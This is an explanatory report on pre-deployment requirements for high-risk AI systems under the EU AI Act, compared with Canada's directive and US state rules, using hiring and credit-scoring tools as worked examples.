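# Pre-deployment requirements for high-risk AI systems: risk tiers, human oversight and audit logging

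## What has to happen before a high-risk AI system is put into use

In a growing number of countries, the law requires AI systems for certain sensitive purposes to be classified, tested, documented and sometimes registered or approved before a company or public body uses them. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical case. If a retailer in France buys such a tool to shortlist candidates for its shops, the tool is high-risk under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The high-risk tier has the strictest conditions short of a ban. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of that tier. Both the retailer and its supplier must meet requirements before the retailer uses the tool.

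Under the AI Act, most of the work falls to the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as it now stands, lists the duties in full. The provider must identify the risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test it before release against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. It must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. It also needs a quality management system, a written set of procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting. The system must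 then pass a conformity assessment, which shows that it meets the legal requirements. For a hiring tool, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Finally, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. It has fewer duties than the provider, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists them. The retailer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Before the tool is used at the workplace, the retailer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A city council that bought the same tool would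 also have to check that it is in the EU database, and not use it if it isn't. The council would then have to register itself and its use of the tool there. It would also have to assess how the tool could affect people's fundamental rights and send the result to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. An employer that builds its own ranking tool is both provider and deployer, and has the duties of both.

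None of these duties applies to hiring tools yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated by its research service in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws.

### The five questions

A Canadian ministry or a company in Colorado that bought the same tool would face different rules. The regimes differ a great deal in what they demand, but each has to settle five things:

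1. Which tier does the system fall in?
2. What evidence must exist before anyone uses it?
3. What must a human be able to do while it runs?
4. What must someone record?
5. Who has to say yes?

A system's risk tier usually depends much more on its purpose than on its technology. The EU classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A program that ranks texts is high-risk if its provider sells it for sorting CVs, but probably not if the provider sells it for sorting restaurant reviews. The Canadian federal government's directive on automated decision-making covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*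 includes AI résumé screening but excludes programs that merely apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

The EU and Canada differ in who can see the evidence about a system. An EU provider writes a technical file and keeps it for ten years in case an authority asks for it. A Canadian department fills in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the department to complete the assessment and release the results before the system goes into production. These rules first covered services to the public, and the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* later extended them to internal services such as recruitment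 and performance management. A rejected applicant to a Canadian department can therefore read the assessment of the hiring tool, but applicants in the EU have no comparable access to the provider's technical file.

Human oversight is broader than having a human in the loop, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Oversight covers all the arrangements that let named people understand, monitor, override and stop a system while it is in use. With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person has approved it. The AI Act requires oversight of every high-risk system, but it does not require, for example, that a recruiter approve each ranking. EU data protection law separately restricts decisions that software makes alone. The Act comes closest to requiring a human in the loop for biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before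 anyone acts on it. Adding a human does not exempt a system from the rules. The Canadian guide, for example, applies the directive even where the software only produces a score and an officer makes the final decision.

Records are usually kept in an audit log, an automatic, time-ordered record of a system's events that lets others check later what happened. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of such logging throughout their lifetime, but leaves most of the logs' content unspecified. The 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, predicts that technical standards will set a minimum list of items, including timestamps, software versions and the actions and decisions of users. For the retailer's tool, that would mean recording which version scored an applicant, when, and whether a recruiter then changed the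 order.

### Who has to say yes

A product can be cleared for sale in three ways, depending on who checks it. The maker of an electric kettle can test it, sign a declaration that it meets EU safety law and put it on sale. The maker of a gas cooker must first have an independent body examine the design. A company may not sell a medicine until a public authority has authorised it.

Under the AI Act, providers of systems for hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses assess their own systems and declare the result. An independent assessor, which EU law calls a notified body, is required for some biometric systems and for products whose own safety laws already require one. Authorisation by the state is rare. A market surveillance authority may allow a particular system to be used before its assessment is complete, but only for a limited time and for exceptional reasons such as public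 security or the protection of life. Police who want to use live facial recognition in a public place normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority for each use, and the system itself must still go through its own assessment.

The CE marking on a ranking tool will therefore record its provider's own judgement, and a retailer would be wrong to treat it as an independent assessment. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's copy, the Commission may extend assessment by notified bodies to hiring and the other self-assessed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies exist. Their number matters because requiring an independent check on every hiring tool protects nobody if there are too few qualified people to carry it out.

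Canada does not fit neatly into any of the three, because the department that wants the system is also part of the state. The department assesses itself, but the law firm Osler notes that, depending on the impact level, the system may also need expert peer review and approval from the deputy head (the department's most senior official) or the Treasury Board (the cabinet committee responsible for government administration).

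### Private firms and government departments

The AI Act applies to both companies and public authorities, and it can apply outside Europe. A provider in California that sells a ranking tool in the EU has the same duties as one in Berlin. The Act also covers foreign providers and deployers when the system's output is used in the EU, so an employer cannot avoid it by having the ranking done abroad.

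Canada's directive binds only part of the federal government, approximately 97 institutions according to the Government of Canada guide. It covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces or the Canada Revenue Agency. A bank in Toronto could buy the same tool that a ministry had to assess and publish a report on, and the bank would have no obligations under the directive. The tool's supplier has no direct duty either, and the directive affects it mainly through the terms that government customers write into their contracts.

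The United States makes a similar division. Federal rules on "high-impact" AI, the American term for high-risk AI, bind federal agencies, while private companies answer to state law and to the regulators of particular products, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices. Two sets of state rules take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, California's new regulations on automated decisions apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law already covers. Colorado's new statute applies to technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about consumers, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. Colorado's earlier law, passed in 2024, was closer to the European model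 and would have required companies that use high-risk systems to adopt risk-management measures. The legislature repealed it before it took effect, and Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the replacement as a narrower law about notice, recordkeeping and human review. China, South Korea and Vietnam all have rules that bind private companies.

### Where the model comes from

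The European rules treat AI as a product under product safety law. EU product laws state in general terms what products such as toys and lifts must achieve, and leave the engineering details to standards bodies. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The AI Act uses the same arrangement. It also has the same legal basis as much of EU product law, a treaty article that allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the single market. Where AI is a safety component of a regulated product, the manufacturer assesses both together and writes one technical file. This has produced some duplication. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets the Commission exempt products from particular AI requirements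 where the product's own law protects people at least as well.

Medical device licensing is the second source. A device regulator approves a machine only for a stated use, demands more evidence when a failure would do more harm, and expects the manufacturer to notify it of changes to the use or design. The AI Act applies the same logic in its reliance on intended purpose and its rules on later changes.

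Impact assessments by government departments come instead from administrative law, which is concerned less with products malfunctioning than with officials treating people unfairly, without giving reasons or a chance to appeal. Canada's directive requires departments to assess the effects of a system, be open about it and offer recourse, and it covers even quite simple software. The AI Act also draws on this tradition. The council in the earlier example must record who its hiring tool is likely to affect, what could go wrong for them, who will oversee the tool and how people can complain. This is in addition to the provider's product assessment.

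### Why AI fits it imperfectly

A large language model has thousands of uses, including some, such as hiring, that its maker may never have considered. The AI Act therefore shifts the provider's duties to whoever changes the system's purpose. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, for a model it did not build and cannot inspect. The original provider must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exception is generous to chatbot companies, because one clear sentence in their terms could leave the employer with only the help its contract secures.

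A further weakness of relying on a system's stated purpose is that the provider chooses what to state. The July 2026 amendments confirm that the provider determines whether its system has a safety function, and they exclude AI that only serves convenience or efficiency. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component regardless, but this rule doesn't help with hiring tools, because their failures don't physically injure anyone.

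A provider can retrain an AI system overnight, and the version in use is then no longer the one that passed the tests. Reassessing the system after every patch would be unworkable, so the law has to specify which changes require a new assessment. The EU requires one after a substantial modification, which is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented from the start do not count. Canada's guide is more concrete. It exempts security patches, routine maintenance and retraining that has no significant effect on the system's capabilities, but requires a new assessment for better analytical capabilities, a different population of clients or a new service. Under either test, the organisation that would have to pay for a reassessment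 is the first to judge whether one is needed.

The hardest problem is measurement. A laboratory can check the current leaking from a kettle against a limit, but nobody has an equivalent limit for unfairness in a hiring shortlist. The European Commission says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a given result, which makes it hard to tell whether, for example, a hiring system put someone at an unfair disadvantage. The Act tells providers to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", but gives no number, and in a self-assessment the provider makes that judgement. Standards might narrow the range of what counts as acceptable, but the Joint Research Centre doubted that they could prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It also found that existing international standards mostly deal with risks to the organisation using AI, while the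 Act is concerned with risks to the people affected. Until better standards exist, two providers could test similar hiring tools against quite different thresholds and both declare conformity.

Writing those standards has been slow. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European Parliament timeline records two missed deadlines, in April and August 2025. The European Union regulation of July 2026 cites the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and it postponed the high-risk rules. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, but doesn't specify how fair or accurate a ranking has to be.

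## How the EU AI Act decides that a system is high-risk

The AI Act has four tiers, which the European Parliament timeline shows as a pyramid. At the top are prohibited practices, such as using AI to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, which has been banned since 2 December 2026. High-risk systems come next. Below them are systems with only transparency duties. For example, the provider of an image generator must mark its output as artificial. All other systems are largely unregulated. General-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, have separate rules based on their capabilities. A system is either in the high-risk tier or outside it, because the Act has no points system like Canada's.

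The same technology can fall into different risk tiers in different settings. An employer may not use software that infers workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside workplaces and schools, the same software is high-risk but not prohibited. These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the most detailed official reading of the classification rules so far.

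The Commission should have published final guidelines by 2 February 2026. Instead, it released a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by a compliance vendor, reported that the Commission intended to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But national authorities will probably use it as their starting point, and a provider that disagrees with it will need to have good reasons documented.

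### AI in products that have their own safety laws

A system can enter the high-risk tier by two routes. The first, in Article 6(1), is for products. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that law must require a conformity assessment by an independent body. Annex I includes the laws on lifts, toys and medical devices. Software that analyses X-rays can be a medical device in its own right. Software that keeps a lift still when someone is in the doorway is a safety component of the lift.

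A product can meet the second condition, which concerns third-party assessment, and still go on sale without such an assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the independent body if it follows harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, confirms that manufacturers keep this option when their product contains high-risk AI, provided they also follow standards covering all the AI requirements. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the draft guidelines interpret the condition broadly, so it covers more AI in regulated products than businesses may have assumed. Under the amendment, a product no longer meets the condition if it needs third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health or safety, such as radio interference.

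The amendment also changed the definition of "safety component", which the legislators thought was too unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The legislators added that a component has a safety function only if it is meant to protect people or property by preventing or reducing such dangers. The exclusion for convenience and efficiency also covers user assistance, performance, automation and quality control, as long as the AI serves only their non-safety aspects.

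Software that predicts which floor a lift will be called to next, to cut waiting times, would normally be excluded from the category of safety components. But it is a safety component if a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open. A provider therefore has to consider how the software could fail, as well as what it is for, before relying on the exclusion.

The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I because manufacturers would otherwise have faced two overlapping sets of rules. Among the products in Annex I, the AI Act's requirements apply directly only to those in Section A. Most of the Act does not apply to Section B, which includes civil aviation, and its requirements have to be applied through each sector's own rules. A factory robot's collision-avoidance system can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but its maker's duties are set out in the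 EU's Machinery Regulation.

The Commission must first write those duties into delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislators. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. In the meantime, machine makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. The move gives them a single rulebook. The amendment is also meant to ensure a "consistent" level of protection for the people who work beside the machines, but how far it does so will depend on the wording of the delegated acts.

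### The eight areas of Annex III

The second route, in Article 6(2), covers specific uses of AI in eight areas, most of them involving decisions about people. The Commission's draft discusses each area in turn.

| Area | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely; categorising them by sensitive characteristics; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
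| Education | Admissions; marking; assessing the right level of education; detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
| Employment | Recruitment and selection; managing working relationships |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; personal credit scores; pricing of life and health insurance; prioritising emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk of becoming a victim or of offending; polygraphs; reliability of evidence; profiling in investigations |
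| Migration and borders | Polygraphs; risk assessment of travellers; asylum and visa applications; identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges and dispute resolution; influencing elections |

A system in one of these areas is high-risk by this route only if its use is listed. The Commission must review the list every year and can add or remove uses by delegated act. Small differences in use can matter. An airport gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is verifying identity and is not high-risk. If the gate also compares the face with a police database, it becomes remote biometric identification. Scoring a person's credit is high-risk, but scoring a company's is not. Under the draft, a bank's check of an owner's finances before lending to the company is not high-risk either.

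Other EU or national law may still forbid a use that is on the list. Putting a person in charge of the final decision does not take a system off the list because, in the European Commission's view, human involvement "cannot change the purpose" of a system.

### General-purpose systems and their terms of service

Listed uses are easy to identify when a provider sells a tool for one job, but a general-purpose chatbot can rank job applicants, mark essays and draft a judge's reasons even if its provider mentions none of these uses. In the general part of its draft, the European Commission says it will treat a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as suitable for a broad range of purposes and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones. This applies particularly where such uses are technically feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The system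 is then high-risk, even if the provider did not have those uses in mind.

An exclusion in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk tier if the provider's other material contradicts it. Suppose a chatbot's terms forbid its use in hiring, but the company's website shows a recruiter using it to shortlist candidates. Under the draft, the chatbot is high-risk, and the company has all the duties of a provider. To stay out of the tier, the company would have to describe the limits on use clearly and concretely, and keep to them in its instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documentation.

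This is a sensible way to deal with insincere disclaimers, but the draft's treatment of providers that don't mention high-risk uses is harder to reconcile with the Act. Under the Act, intended purpose depends on what the provider specifies, and uses outside it have a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The draft makes foreseeability part of the test for intended purpose. Taken literally, it would classify almost any assistant advertised as suitable for any task as high-risk unless its provider listed excluded uses. Most providers would presumably do so, and employers who ignored the list would take on the provider's duties. The Court of Justice might also prefer the Act's narrower definition.

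### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The provider of a system with a listed use can still exempt it, if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption isn't available for AI that enters the tier through the product route. Under Article 6(3), a system qualifies if it is intended to do any one of four things:

1. Perform a narrow procedural task. Sorting school applications by the year group applied for qualifies. Scoring them does not, and neither does labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful", because that is already a judgement about the case.
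2. Improve the result of a human activity that is already complete. A program may flag contradictions in an official's finished report or adapt it for blind readers. It may not propose a substantially different decision.
3. Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. The usual example is software that notices inconsistencies in a teacher's marking. Someone may change a mark as a result, but only after a proper human review that considers the original evidence again.
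4. Perform a preparatory task for an assessment. Finding the relevant legal provisions for a benefits officer qualifies, and recommending a decision on the claim does not.

The first and last conditions overlap. The draft separates them by timing. A preparatory task comes before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. The draft also says that a provider who meets one condition need not separately assess the risk of harm. But the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, and always in light of the Act's statement that an exempt system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. How people work with a system may help to show that its task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot make a ranking tool exempt by requiring a recruiter to click "approve".

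Splitting a system into parts doesn't avoid the high-risk classification either. If one module extracts data from benefit claims, a second compares them with past cases and a third drafts a recommendation, the draft treats all three as one high-risk system, even if the first would be exempt on its own. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked steps for a high-risk purpose. A component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the examination of an individual case.

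A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. The rule applies only to systems with a listed use, so it does not make every advertising profile high-risk. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, since it may involve no prediction or judgement about them. Assessing the risk of a shipping container from its route and contents isn't necessarily profiling either.

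A system can lose the exemption by profiling people other than those the decision is about. The draft describes a system that checks whether recruiters are departing from the company's usual hiring patterns, which would normally fit the third condition. If the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and loses the exemption, even though it never evaluates an applicant.

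### What an exempt provider must write down and register

The provider assesses whether its own system is exempt and doesn't need an authority's approval, but it must document the assessment before selling the system or putting it into service. According to the draft, the document should explain the system's intended purpose, which listed use it falls under, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not perform profiling. An authority can ask for the document at any time.

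The provider must also register the exempt system in the EU database. The current form, on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, requires the provider's details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition the provider relies on for the exemption. The original form, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, also required a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the countries where the system was available. The July amendment removed these two items but kept the duty to register.

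The shorter form, which the legislators described as more proportionate, will save a provider very little work, because the provider must still write the full reasoning for its own files. The loss to the public is greater, because a journalist or trade union looking up a hiring tool will see that its provider considers it a "narrow procedural task", but not why. A market surveillance authority can still ask for the reasons, but the form will no longer show whether the system is on sale in its country.

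### One hiring tool in three versions

The tool in the retailer example reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives the recruiter a list of the five best candidates. It is an AI system because it infers scores from the data it receives. It is not part of a product with its own safety law, so the relevant list is Annex III, which includes recruitment and selection. None of the four conditions for an exemption applies. Ranking is an evaluation, and it happens before the recruiter has assessed anyone, so it cannot be improving finished work. The European Commission's *Employment* page classifies a nearly identical tool as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters can override the rankings. Even if one of the conditions did apply, the tool would not be exempt if its scores predict how well each applicant would do the job, because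 that is profiling.

The second version only converts CVs into a common format, so that every applicant's education appears in the same place. It is still used in recruitment, but it leaves all the judgement to the recruiter. On its page, the Commission describes a closely similar tool as exempt, one that organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the point of Article 6(3) that deals with preparatory tasks. This small slip matters because the provider has to enter the condition it relies on in the EU database. The provider could reasonably enter both, since the draft accepts that a narrow procedural task carried out before an assessment may satisfy both conditions. It would then write its assessment, register the converter and have none of the other duties of a high-risk provider.

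The exemption would no longer apply if the provider sold the converter as the first stage of its ranking tool, because the draft would then treat the two as one system.

In the third version, the provider adds a line to each reformatted CV estimating how likely the applicant is to leave within a year, based on gaps and short jobs in their employment history. The tool now automatically predicts a person's behaviour from their personal data, which is profiling, so it is high-risk even if the rest of the tool is unchanged and recruiters ignore the new line. A different addition might not have made the tool high-risk. For example, the Commission's page exempts a tool that checks an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed", because it establishes a fact and leaves the assessment to others.

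The boundary between searching and shortlisting is less clear. According to the Commission, a database of CVs that recruiters can search is exempt, but a sourcing tool that takes a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist of matching people is high-risk. A recruiter looking for candidates with five years' experience and a forklift licence might get the same names from both. The sourcing tool also searches social media and job boards, and the Commission stresses that it identifies and filters candidates, but a good search function does some of that too. A search function that puts the "most relevant" CVs first is hard to distinguish from a ranking tool.

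The classification also depends on who uses the system. A program that tells job seekers how to adapt their CV to a vacancy is outside the listed use, because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees its advice. If an employer used very similar technology to compare the CV with the vacancy, that system would be high-risk.

### Too wide or too narrow

Law firms that advise businesses have mostly warned that the high-risk tier is broad. Osborne Clarke expects the exemption to be narrower than many providers anticipate. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* finds that a substantial proportion of AI uses in human resources fall outside the exemption, and advises employers not to count on a human in the loop to change the result. The Commission's examples support these warnings. A system that tests pilots' eyesight and reaction speed against fixed thresholds is high-risk when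 an airline uses it in recruitment, so its provider needs the full set of documents, tests and controls, even though many people would regard the system as a measuring instrument.

The opposite criticism is that the tier is too narrow in practice because providers decide for themselves whether their systems belong in it. They have an obvious incentive to claim an exemption, which replaces all the duties of a high-risk provider with a memo and a short database entry, and removes the deployer's duties too. If a provider wrongly exempts a ranking tool, the retailer that buys it may see no reason to tell applicants about it, and applicants who don't know that software ranked them are unlikely to complain. The Commission encourages buyers to check the database, but the entry will only show the provider's conclusion.

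Under the Act, market surveillance authorities can evaluate a system they suspect is misclassified, order the provider to comply, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. This works only if an authority has a reason to investigate. Researchers and competitors will find it harder to provide that reason because the public form no longer includes the grounds for exemption.

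The dispute over the whole July amendment was similar. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the European consumer organisation BEUC criticised the amendment for weakening protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification.

The second criticism seems more serious for hiring tools. A wrong exemption may never be discovered, whereas a definition that is too wide costs money and the Commission can correct it by amending the list or adding conditions to the exemption. The database will also miss some of the worst cases, because a provider has to document and register an exemption only if it accepts that its system has a listed use. A provider that decides its shortlisting software is "just a search engine", not a tool for selecting people, does not have to file anything.

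## Conformity assessment and registration under the EU AI Act

Suppose a company in Dublin wants to start selling a credit-scoring model to banks once the high-risk rules apply. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate how likely they are to default. The company will spend little time on classification, because the Act lists scoring a person's credit as a high-risk use, and the exemption in Article 6(3) is not available for profiling, which includes predicting whether someone will repay a loan. Most of the company's work is in the steps that follow, nearly all of which produce a document.

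### From the risk file to the CE marking

The work begins with risk management, which the European Commission's *Article 9* page describes as a cycle that continues throughout the system's life. The company must identify the risks the model could pose to health, safety or fundamental rights, and estimate them for both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. In normal use, a credit model might reject reliable borrowers from one ethnic group more often than those from other groups. A bank might also misuse the score for a purpose it wasn't built for, such as hiring. The company must remove or reduce such risks through the model's design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give banks the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. It can leave out risks that neither design nor technical information could reasonably reduce.

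This step produces a risk file and a set of tests. The company chooses its own metrics and pass marks, but must do so before testing. For example, it might require that, given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model rates the defaulter as riskier at least 80% of the time. It might also require that the rejection rate for good borrowers differ by no more than two percentage points between men and women, though the Act prescribes neither figure.

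The next requirement, data governance, is that training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a law firm's copy of this part of the original Act. The company records where its data came from, how it prepared them, which biases it looked for and what is missing. Lenders' records always have a large gap because nobody knows whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

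Checking for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally stops companies from processing. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added an exception for bias checks in a new Article 4a. A company may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict access to the data, protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation, keep it from third parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed the data. Banks can now use the exception to check for bias in their own lending, but Article 4a does not require them to.

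The technical documentation collects all this in one file, which the company must prepare before the first sale. It describes the model and how the company built it, tested it and will monitor it after the sale. It must also show that people can oversee the model and that the model keeps logs automatically. Small and medium-sized companies may complete a simplified form instead. The July amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. The European Commission estimated that extending such benefits would help another 8,250 companies.

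The file's test results must cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company must state the model's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in its instructions to banks. It must also show that the model copes with input errors and resists attacks, such as tampering with the training data. If the model learns from its own results, the company must guard against feedback loops. For instance, if a model learns only from loans it recommended, its mistakes about rejected applicants may never be corrected. If a system also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that law's requirements can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

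The quality management system concerns the company more than the model. *Article 17* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires written policies, procedures and instructions, including a strategy for complying with the Act. These must also state what managers and staff are responsible for. A ten-person company can have a simpler system than a large one, as long as its products meet the same standard. If the company later builds a second model, it can reuse most of this work.

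The company carries out the conformity assessment only after that. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure, which fits on less than a page. The company verifies that its quality management system meets the legal requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the model also meets them, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. Nobody outside the company takes part, and the procedure produces no certificate.

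The company signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years. By signing, the company takes responsibility for the model's compliance, so a market surveillance authority that later finds a fault knows whom to pursue. The company then adds the CE marking. Because the model is purely digital, the marking can be digital too, provided that banks can easily find it in the interface or through a machine-readable code.

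Finally, the company must register itself and its model in the EU database before putting the model on the market, according to Springlex's *Article 49 Registration*, an unofficial copy of the article. Under Annex VIII to the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the entry must include the model's purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, the countries where it is available, the declaration and the instructions for use. A rejected borrower can therefore look up roughly how the model works, but not how well it performed in tests unless the instructions include the results.

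Providers of systems used by police, migration, asylum and border authorities register them in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can consult. *Article 49, EU AI Act*, another unofficial copy, shows that these entries omit the description of the system's data and logic and any notified body's certificate. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead.

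### Who carries out the assessment

The credit-scoring company assesses its own model because the model belongs to one of the seven areas of Annex III for which the Act provides no alternative to self-assessment. Different rules apply to biometric systems and regulated products.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
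| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires |

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider of a biometric system can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the "common specifications" that the Commission writes in their place. Otherwise, a company selling emotion-recognition software, for example, must go to a notified body. If its customers are police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Biometric systems will therefore get less outside scrutiny once standards exist. For credit scoring, who assesses the model does not depend on whether standards exist.

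Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, as a self-assessing provider does, and keeps the quality system under surveillance afterwards. It can also ask for the training data and run its own tests. The credit-scoring company will face no comparable outside review unless a market surveillance authority investigates it.

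When a notified body examines a regulated product that contains AI, such as a medical device, it checks the AI requirements together with those of the product's own law. The July amendment made clear that it must also check the manufacturer's quality management system for AI. The amendment also settled that systems which are high-risk by both routes, such as medical software that decides which emergency patients to treat first, follow the product procedure.

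The amendment also tries to increase the supply of assessors. A notified body that already works under a product law can start assessing AI if its existing approval covered points such as independence and competence, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. One application can cover both laws where the product law allows it. Each designation lists the systems the body may assess, using codes for the type of product or biometric system and for the underlying technology. Generative AI has its own code, and agents fall under "emerging" technologies, so knowing how to test image recognition does not automatically qualify a body to test either.

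### The Commission's part in assessment

The amendment also made the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for any third-party assessments required for the AI systems it supervises. It now supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission must delegate each assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the provider pays.

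The AI Office will assess few systems before they go on the market. It does not supervise systems related to regulated products, even when a developer builds the system on its own model, and among the uses in Annex III, only biometrics can require third-party assessment. The office's new role will therefore mostly concern products such as an emotion-recognition system that a developer builds on its own model. The office would also supervise a hiring tool built this way, but the developer would still assess the tool without a third party.

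Banks' own systems mostly stay outside this arrangement. The amendment keeps a bank-provided credit-scoring system under the national financial supervisors that already oversee it, even if the bank also built the underlying general-purpose model.

### What a bank must do before using the model

A bank that buys the credit-scoring model has to assess what it could do to people's fundamental rights. Most private companies don't have this duty. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists those that do:

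- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, for every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure
- any organisation that uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance

The European Commission's *Recital 96* page names education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services that private organisations may provide. A private school that uses AI to mark exams would probably need an assessment, but a supermarket that uses AI to hire cashiers would not.

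The bank must cover the same points as the council with the hiring tool, including who is affected and how complaints are handled. It must also describe where the model fits into its lending process, and how long and how often the model will be used. Much of this overlaps with the impact assessment that data protection law may already require, and since July the bank may copy or refer to the relevant parts of that assessment. It may also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar use, or on one by the provider. It must update its own assessment when circumstances change.

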